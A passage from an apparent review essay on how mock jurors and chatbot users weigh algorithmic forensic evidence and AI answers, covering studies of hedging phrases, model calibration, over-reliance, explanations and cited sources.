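The images had no clear effect either, though they may have slightly lowered jurors' opinion of firearms evidence as a field. All the illustrated versions showed the rifling of a barrel, a fired bullet and scratches under a microscope. The versions with the algorithm also showed the grid of scores and examples of matching and non-matching signatures. These pictures showed jurors something about how the comparison worked, unlike the decorative photographs in some psychological research.

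Participants felt that they understood the program less well than the examiner's own comparison. Of the 259 people who read about both, 81% gave the examiner's method one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale of understanding, and 61% did the same for the program. Nobody tested how well they actually understood either method. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest that mathematical language may have put some people off an explanation that was not very technical.

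The researchers had worried that jurors would take the match score for a probability, but found no sign of it. Participants' estimates did not cluster around the score when compared with those of people who had not seen it. The inconclusive case is the best test, because the scores for the elimination and the identification, 0.034 and 0.989, are close to what jurors might estimate anyway. For the inconclusive case, the researchers used graphs to compare 86 people who saw the score of 0.34 with 105 who did not. The result is reassuring, but it would not rule out that a minority misread the number.

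### Why the null result is weak evidence

Across all twelve versions, 508 of the 569 participants (89%) gave the examiner's comparison one of the top two ratings for reliability on a seven-point scale, and 535 gave one of the top two ratings for credibility. Rogers and Vanderplas call this scale compression, because nearly all the answers fell in a small part of the scale and the ratings could not separate people whose opinions differed. They compare it to an exam with an average mark of 95, which cannot distinguish good students from excellent ones.

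Compression makes increases especially hard to detect. A participant who already considers the examiner "extremely reliable" cannot give a higher rating if an algorithm then confirms the result. The algorithm could therefore have made many jurors more certain without changing any of their answers.

The conviction question did not have this problem, because 62% left plenty of room for the rate to rise or fall. But only people who heard an identification are informative about it, and of those, 75 also heard the algorithm testimony and 107 did not. An experiment with groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 20 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. This study would probably have missed an increase in convictions from 55% to 65%, which would matter a great deal to defendants.

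The experiment also left the algorithm little room to affect jurors, because they trusted the examiner and the program always agreed with him. A second opinion adds most when the first is in doubt or the two conflict, and courts will eventually see a program that contradicts an expert. The versions with the algorithm also combined a score, a new witness, a longer transcript and an account of the program's limits, so the stated limits could have cancelled out any trust gained from the number.

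Rogers and Vanderplas draw much the same lesson and treat their results as a source of hypotheses. They recommend weakening the case by adding error rates, wrongful convictions or stronger questioning of the examiner, so that ratings start nearer the middle. They also began a follow-up study to compare other ways of asking, such as probabilities, bets and a simple opinion of guilt. They planned to add drawings of the speakers to the transcript because some participants may not have realised which side each witness testified for.

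A related firearms study summarised by CSAFE found that more cautious wording made little difference. Jurors convicted significantly more often after hearing either "identification" or "cannot exclude" than after hearing "inconclusive". An examiner who cannot exclude a gun may have only weak evidence that it was used, so jurors who treat the two phrases alike miss most of the difference between them.

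### Other tests of technology and AI

Very few experiments vary the technology behind a piece of forensic evidence and measure what jurors do. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), which predates the current wave of AI, did so in an online experiment and a realistic jury simulation. The researchers varied the technology's sophistication, whether anyone had scientifically tested the method, and the examiner's experience. Sophistication had no effect on how strong jurors thought the evidence was. The examiner's background and experience had a strong effect in both experiments, while scientific testing had some effect online and none in the simulation.

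A witness's long career influenced jurors more than a test of the method did, even though the test is better evidence of accuracy. That is a poor basis for matched deference. The result also suggests that an algorithm's credibility in court may come from whoever presents it. Source labels affect how much consumers rely on a bare estimate, but they could matter less when a confident witness describes the result.

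Two student projects address AI more directly, but they offer little evidence. *Hypothetical Courtroom*, a college showcase abstract that appears to be student work, describes a mock trial of a defendant with psychopathic traits. Participants had significantly less confidence in the expert witness after learning that the expert had used AI. The abstract does not report any change in verdicts, and it does not separate doubts about AI from doubts about an expert who relies on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (2025), a student conference abstract from Texas, describes a plan to compare face recognition with an eyewitness and with physical evidence, but gives no results.

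More recent mock-jury work on AI has tended to examine blame rather than reliance on machine evidence. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 participants divided the blame for harm involving a generative AI system, and about a third assigned some of it to the system. Beliefs about whether a machine is at fault may influence whether jurors trust its evidence, but the experiment did not test that.

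No mock-jury study appears to have been published on DNA-mixture software, although US courts have dealt with it for years, or on a face-recognition match as the main evidence at trial. To test whether jurors can reject a wrong score, researchers would have to show them a program's results for pairs of bullets whose true source is known, including some wrong results, and compare how often jurors believed the correct and incorrect ones.

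## Wording, length and fluency in chatbot answers

In court, a human witness presents a program's conclusion, often with a number. Chatbot users usually have neither a witness nor a number, so they have to judge from a few paragraphs of prose how likely the answer is to be right. Tone, hedges such as "I'm not sure", length and speed then act as signals of confidence, whether or not anyone designed them to. These signals can lead users to rely more on right answers than on wrong ones only if they differ between the two.

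### What the prose leaves out

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which builds a reply piece by piece, calculating a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. These probabilities partly indicate whether an answer is right. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. For a short free answer, they can ask the model whether its answer is true or false and take the probability of "true". Users seldom see these numbers, and a model could give answer C a probability of only 46% and still write a paragraph firmly explaining why C is correct.

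In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest two possible causes of this mismatch, though they tested neither. Developers train models partly on people's choices between alternative replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so training may reward a convincing style. The order of the text may also matter, because once a model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it.

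One study measured how much information users lose. It showed 122 US adults questions together with an answer and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions at levels from high school to professional exams, and the small GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was correct.

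Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a measure of this ability where guessing scores 0.5, participants' ratings scored only 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 on the exam questions and 0.78 on the trivia.

Participants may have overestimated the models' accuracy partly because the test was unusually hard. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its set correctly and PaLM 2 50%. Anyone who expected a chatbot's ordinary performance would have guessed too high. But the difficulty doesn't explain why participants were so much worse than the models' own probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same questions. Expertise didn't seem to help either. With GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error was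 about 29 points both for people who thought they knew a topic well and for those who did not.

### Certainty phrases and length

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation. Each version expressed low, medium or high certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and was long, short or limited to that phrase and the answer. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had 9.

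As intended, ratings were lowest for "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure" with all three models. Long explanations made people more confident in the answer than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than the bare phrase. Yet separation was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare phrases, so the extra text did not help people identify the right answers. Longer explanations also contain more reasons, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of word count.

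Readers can also miss what a long answer leaves out. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, with optional advice from GPT-4. The researchers had removed one key step from each piece of advice. People who chose to take or rely on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but did not check it thoroughly and missed key information. In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

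Speed is the least studied of these cues. Colombatto and Fleming's participants took a robot's quick choices as a sign of confidence, but they were watching it detect visual patterns and had no text to read.

Steyvers and colleagues also asked what would happen if the certainty phrase depended on the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed the ratings they had already collected, keeping only those where the phrase happened to suit the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. These ratings were closer to the models' actual accuracy than ratings of the ordinary explanations were, and they also separated right answers from wrong ones better.

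This is good evidence that ordinary words can convey useful information about individual answers. It probably understates the effect in one respect, because each participant saw both suitable and unsuitable phrases and had little reason to take them seriously. Users who learned that the phrases were reliable might respond more strongly.

Better ratings did not lead to better decisions, however. In the multiple-choice tasks, participants' own answers were no more accurate when the phrase matched the model's confidence. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income-prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people had no better source of answers when the model was unsure.

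### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 participants eight yes/no medical questions that most lay people would not know the answers to. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and all could use any resource, including web searches, to find or check answers. The researchers took the AI answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong.

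One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third group, half the answers began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one.

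First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of participants' final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same directions (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy), but neither effect was statistically significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment did not establish that first-person hedges work better. Participants without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%.

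Participants interpreted the two kinds of hedge somewhat differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often attributed it to a hard question or conflicting information. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones.

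Kim and colleagues separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones in an exploratory analysis. Every question had only two possible answers, so their accuracy figures also show how often participants agreed with the AI.

| Group and type of answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 |
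| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 |
| No AI (same answer as the AI would have given) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 |

A first-person hedge cut the odds of agreement by about 30% for both right and wrong answers. An impersonal hedge cut them by about 73% for right answers and 47% for wrong ones. The effect looks larger for wrong answers when measured in percentage points (a drop of 8.4, against 3.0 for right answers, with the first-person hedge), but agreement with right answers was already above 90%, where the same change in odds produces a smaller drop in points. The immediate effect of a hedge was therefore close to a general reduction in agreement, as one would expect from hedges that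 carried no information about which answers were right.

The larger difference is between groups. People who saw some first-person hedges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even when the answer in front of them had no hedge. Their accuracy was about the same on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Occasional hedges may have reminded them that the system could be wrong, so they examined all its answers more carefully. They reported searching the web themselves more often for hedged answers (34.1%) than for unhedged ones (23.0%). But the groups did not differ significantly in how much they searched overall, so this explanation is plausible but tentative.

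If the improvement comes from checking, it depends on people being able to check the answer. A juror who hears a hedged conclusion and cannot look anything up might only become more sceptical.

The AI's low accuracy also made scepticism unusually helpful. Suppose people responded to hedges as they did here, but the AI was right 95% of the time. An impersonal hedge would then lower the chance of a correct final answer from about 92% to 81%, and a first-person hedge would lower it from about 90% to 87%. First-person hedges placed at random would help only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. As models become more accurate, hedging every answer does more harm, and it matters more that the hedges are on the doubtful answers.

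### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

A model can hedge the answers that are most likely to be wrong only if it can usefully estimate its own accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and two versions of Meta's Llama) to state their confidence in their answers to yes/no reasoning questions. An algorithm generated the questions, so they were unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

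All five models were overconfident, by 20% for o1 and up to 60% for GPT-3.5. Their average stated confidence was very similar although their accuracy differed greatly, so a user could not have used it to tell which model was more accurate. People who answered a sample of the same questions were right 66% of the time and estimated that they were right 70% of the time.

Within each model, however, higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, although the models overstated how accurate they were. When the three most accurate models stated complete confidence, they were right roughly 80% to 86% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, each 10-point fall in stated confidence went with a fall of about 25 points in accuracy. At that rate, an answer given with 90% confidence would have been right only about 55% to 61% of the time.

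Sun and colleagues also tested how these numbers affect users. Participants answered a question, saw a model's answer with or without its stated confidence, and could then revise their own answer. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. Adding the stated confidence did not raise accuracy significantly further, but participants' overconfidence grew by 7.6 points with it and 4.2 points without it. Answers at 80% to 90% confidence did not improve participants' accuracy but still made them more overconfident. Participants who had been unsure of their own answers showed the largest increases in both accuracy and overconfidence.

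The models in that study are now well out of date, and its percentages should not be applied to the systems people use in late 2026. A small check from July 2026 suggests that chatbots still give confident wrong answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) put six questions about visual details in films to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were often right, but all three failed to identify the car that a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy, a 2008 Toyota Aygo. GPT-5.5's answer was a scooter, Gemini's was the bus, and Claude's was a 2016 Toyota Auris, for which it cited an online database of cars in films.

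None of the three incorrect replies expressed any doubt, and all were as fluent and detailed as the correct replies to other questions. Six questions are far too few to measure calibration, and the researchers had chosen them to produce errors. But a user who saw only these replies would have found little in the wording to suggest which ones to check.

### When the model is nearly always wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues used the same film questions to study whether people still admit ignorance when a chatbot is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, some people could consult the model Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Everyone could answer "I don't know" or leave the box blank. In the first experiment, participants did so in 36% of responses without AI and 6% with it. In a replication that used stored wrong answers from the model, the figures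 were 44% and 3%.

The three later experiments added payment for accuracy. Participants in the paid groups gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
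|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in these three studies, access to the AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In Study 2, it also raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. Because correct answers fell, some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own, rather than only filling in blanks with errors.

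Payment made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI an average of 4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 in Study 3, and got more answers right. But the improvement was small compared with the harm from having access to the AI. If the payment rule had applied in Study 3, the average participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and the average participant without it about 3 cents.

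Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who accepted the advice cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The tool was unreliable on these questions, but the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions on which it would fail. Someone who expects a chatbot to know about films, and has no better source, may be acting reasonably in accepting its answer.

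Using a deliberately poor model shows how people respond to plausible errors on an unfamiliar subject. Participants seldom noticed the errors and became far more confident. This design cannot show whether access to AI helps or harms people on balance, because the same willingness to answer would have produced higher scores with a model that was usually right. It also cannot show how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice (their sensitivity), because participants saw hardly any correct advice.

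The experiments also do not establish what role fluency plays. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, but they did not compare fluent answers with clumsy, terse or hedged ones. People may be less inclined to say "I don't know" when they have any answer in front of them, fluent or not.

### "Cognitive surrender"

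In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School varied whether the AI was right, which let them measure people's sensitivity to its accuracy. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists commonly distinguish fast intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2), and Shaw and Nave add AI as "System 3". In a 2026 summary, Wharton Executive Education describes System 3 as being as influential in today's decisions as the other two. The three experiments used only one type of puzzle, which is too narrow a basis for that claim.

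In one study, 1,372 participants solved seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The AI was wrong about half the time, but access still raised average accuracy to about 51%. Access also raised people's confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and confidence was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI.

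Participants who consulted the chatbot gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to reach by themselves, and some participants would have given it anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm, because it comes from a comparison of randomly assigned groups that includes people who had access to the chatbot but never used it.

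Shaw and Nave describe surrender as more likely when output is fast, fluent and confident, but like Marcoccia and colleagues, they did not vary any of these qualities. They did vary how much time participants had. With 30 seconds for each puzzle, people who consulted the chatbot followed it 67.4% of the time when it was right and 72.3% when it was wrong. They showed no sign of sensitivity to whether it was right, but the difference from people without a time limit was not significant.

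Payment combined with feedback had a much larger effect. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, this raised the rate of following correct answers from 87.6% to 92.2% and lowered the rate of following wrong ones from 80.0% to 57.7%. Sensitivity, the gap between the two rates, rose from about 8 points to 35, so people deferred more selectively to the chatbot even though its wording hadn't changed.

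Payment alone had much less effect in the film experiments. Feedback may explain the difference, since it showed participants that the chatbot was often wrong, but Shaw and Nave always combined it with payment, so their results don't show the effect of feedback alone. The difference in tasks probably matters too, because people who doubt an answer to a reasoning puzzle can work through it again, but they can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they have never seen.

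## Explanations, reasons and sources

When a machine gives reasons for its answer, people can check the reasons as well as the answer. If wrong answers tend to come with weak reasons, people who read the reasons should be better at deciding which answers to follow. Explanations would then increase sensitivity, unlike tone and length, which mostly do not. But a fluent case for a wrong answer may only make people more willing to accept it. Experiments have found both effects.

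### What an explanation can contain

A feature explanation marks the parts of the input that most influenced the machine's conclusion. For a program that judges whether a beer review is favourable, it might highlight words such as "crisp" or "stale". Most such programs are too complex to read directly, so a popular method called LIME builds a much simpler model that imitates the program on similar cases, and highlights the words that matter most in that model. Heat maps similarly highlight parts of an image.

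Other models are simple enough to show in full. A formula for the price of a flat might add a set amount for each bathroom and each square foot, and readers can reproduce its result with simple arithmetic. Lawyers and policymakers have another reason to want such models, because they can check a readable formula for forbidden factors such as race.

A written rationale is an argument for the answer in ordinary prose, and chatbots usually supply one without being asked. Cited evidence, such as a link or a quoted document, comes from outside the machine.

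People can easily mistake a rationale for an account of how the machine reached its answer. Language models write text that supports their answers, but the text may not describe how they produced them. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Many thought its responses described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers, though three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea. For someone deciding whether to accept an answer, it matters more that the stated reasons are true and support the answer than that they describe how the machine reached it.

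### Highlighted words and short rationales

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined eight of them and found that in every one the machine alone had outperformed the people it was helping. In one, people telling deceptive reviews from genuine ones were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the machine alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people follow such a machine more often would have raised their scores, so these results could not show whether explanations improved people's judgment or just made them defer more.

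Bansal and colleagues therefore tested an AI that was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants and kept about 100 in each group after screening. Participants either judged 50 beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 law-school admission questions, and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted phrases for reviews and a rationale of one or two sentences for law-school questions, which the researchers adapted from a textbook or wrote themselves.

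The AI's help raised accuracy, but explanations did not raise it further. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence score, and 88% when highlights were added as an explanation. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would happen if explanations made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right. This effect can be hard to see in average accuracy, because with 42 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, a one-point gain on the right ones offsets a loss of about five points on the wrong ones.

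Participants nevertheless liked good explanations. On beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful when the display showed highlights chosen by a person and also marked the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. When the display showed only a confidence score, 57% did.

This was a hard test for explanations because the confidence score already pointed to most of the AI's errors. On each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the half where it was less confident. An explanation might have added more to a recommendation shown without a confidence score.

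Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI misjudged a book review, people who saw its highlights were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise these mistakes, and that they learned to rely on the AI less after seeing a few obvious ones. If so, the highlights were less misleading where readers could judge the review unaided.

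### A formula that people could read

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a simple model is a better candidate, since people can see exactly what it does. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. One version of the model started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another used eight facts about the flat. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its estimates. The two versions gave the same estimates for all but one of the flats in the first two experiments.

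People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's estimates followed theirs. This was so even though, on ordinary flats, those who saw the formula would have done better to adopt its estimates unchanged.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this estimate than people who could not. The researchers had invented that flat, so it had no true price. But the same weakness appeared with a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who saw a formula made less accurate final estimates of its price.

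Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat itself. In their fourth experiment, some participants saw a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message moved estimates away from the model's, and the difference between people who saw the formula and people who did not essentially disappeared. There was also no such difference in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before seeing the model.

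The formula made the arithmetic easy to check, but the arithmetic was correct. The mistake was applying the formula to a flat unlike the ones used to build it, and people could discover that only by looking at the flat. A plain warning about the layout helped them more than full access to the model.

### The cost of checking

The best reply to these discouraging results is that most of the explanations did not make errors easier to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking a machine against the benefits, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if checking takes much less effort than doing the task. In their view, earlier experiments had mostly used tasks where the two took about the same effort. For example, someone checking a rationale about a reading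 passage has to read the passage, and by then could have answered the question.

An invented example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a right answer earns 10 cents, solving the task takes effort that a person values at 4 cents, and the machine is right 80% of the time. Following it blindly earns 8 cents on average, while solving every task alone earns 6. A person who checks each answer, and solves the task only after finding an error, earns 9.2 cents minus the cost of the check. If checks never miss an error and people who solve the task always get it right, checking beats following blindly when

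cost of a check < chance that the machine is wrong × (reward − effort of solving the task)

Here the limit is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 cents. A reward of 15 cents would raise it to 2.2 cents, so people have more reason to check when more depends on the answer. If the machine were right 95% of the time and the reward stayed at 10 cents, the limit would fall to 0.3 cents. Explanations therefore have to become easier to check as machines improve, or people will have good reason to stop checking.

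Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies, in which 731 participants looked for the exits of mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted its wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one, which matches the older findings. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and did so more when they were easier to understand. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations of harder mazes.

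These results show that over-reliance is not simply a fixed habit. But mazes are an unusually favorable case, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it hits a wall. Most conclusions that machines give to lay people cannot be checked so easily.

### Reasons for pictures and reasons for arguments

If a rationale's effect depends on how much effort checking takes, the same kind of rationale should work better in some tasks than in others. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written rationale or a heat map, and could revise their choice at each step.

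Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 before they saw the answer, 3.61 after it and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation therefore made people more confident without making them more accurate. A second study of visual puzzles, with 100 people, also found no significant gain in accuracy from adding a rationale, a heat map or the AI's probabilities to its answer.

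The third study used law-school admission questions. The AI was right 60% of the time, and each group had 20 people.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose it when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Rationale written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Rationale written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
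| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's rationales helped people both accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones, which persuasion alone cannot explain. One plausible reason is that readers can compare a rationale with the argument printed beside it, whereas to check a written description of a visual pattern, they have to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

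The type of task cannot be the whole explanation, because Bansal and colleagues also used law-school questions, and the 2026 study took its expert rationales from their work. For each wrong option, Bansal and colleagues deliberately wrote a supporting argument in the same style as the argument for the correct one. The AI's own arguments for wrong answers may have had flaws that were easier to spot. Groups of 20 are also small enough for a few able participants to affect the result. The paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which is probably a mistake. The result is promising but needs to be replicated.

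### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Factual questions are harder to check by reasoning alone. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. A fictional AI called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

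| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Some of the differences are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than right ones.

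Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6, but the experiment did not establish that the two increases differ. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI's justification almost the same when the answer was right (5.52) as when it was wrong (5.51). Explanations also reduced the share of cases in which people would have asked a follow-up question from about two thirds to 28%, whether or not the answer was correct.

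Providing sources increased agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, so sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones instead of only changing how often they agreed overall. Adding an explanation to the sources weakened this benefit.

The display that leads to the most correct answers depends on the AI's accuracy. In the experiment, where the AI was right half the time, sources without an explanation did best, with 52.6% of final answers correct. If people agreed at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would answer correctly 63% of the time with the answer alone, 69% with sources, 72% with an explanation and 74% with both. A designer of a very accurate system therefore has a reason to include explanations even though they increase over-reliance.

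Participants opened at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they did not, compared with 19.5% when there were no sources. By a rough calculation, slightly more than half of the improvement over having no sources came from the cases where someone opened one. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, and most of those who opened one still ended up with the AI's wrong answer.

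The sources were also better than many that chatbots cite. All of them were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Sources can also mislead people when they appear to support a mistake. The physicians described earlier accepted wrong advice far more often when it came with a supporting citation.

Contradictions within an explanation also helped people notice errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other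 ways. The result also suggests that most people either missed a contradiction or did not act on it.

### Evidence within reach

The low rate of clicking may reflect the effort of following links. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) reduced that effort in *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents on the same screen. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

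Sixty-four percent of all participants opened both documents for every claim, and they named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen. They used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its incorrect ones. The explanations did not significantly change either rate, and the gap was 37 to 39 percentage points in all three groups.

Participants read less when they had an explanation. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% with one. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and people turned to the originals when an explanation looked weak. It could do harm if the explanations were less faithful to the documents.

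Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence improved people's decisions. Warren and colleagues also removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants looked for other signs of quality and trusted documents more if they contained statistics, although a statistic without a known source is no more trustworthy than an unsourced claim made in words.

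An explanation can also direct people to evidence they already have. In the quiz tournament reported in *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams of experienced trivia players saw answers and explanations from two AIs after making their own guess. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. One team initially agreed with one AI but switched to the other AI's correct answer because its explanation drew on the wording of the question.

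The tournament also showed that people's choices can follow the quality of an explanation only loosely. An AI judge rated how well each explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was, and these ratings were good predictors of whether the answer was correct. The players' choices followed more superficial features, such as quotation marks and words shared with the question. Use of evidence from the question was the only feature among the six best predictors of both correctness and choice. These are correlations from only 23 enthusiasts, and the AIs that cited clues may have been better in other ways.

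### Scores for the explanation itself

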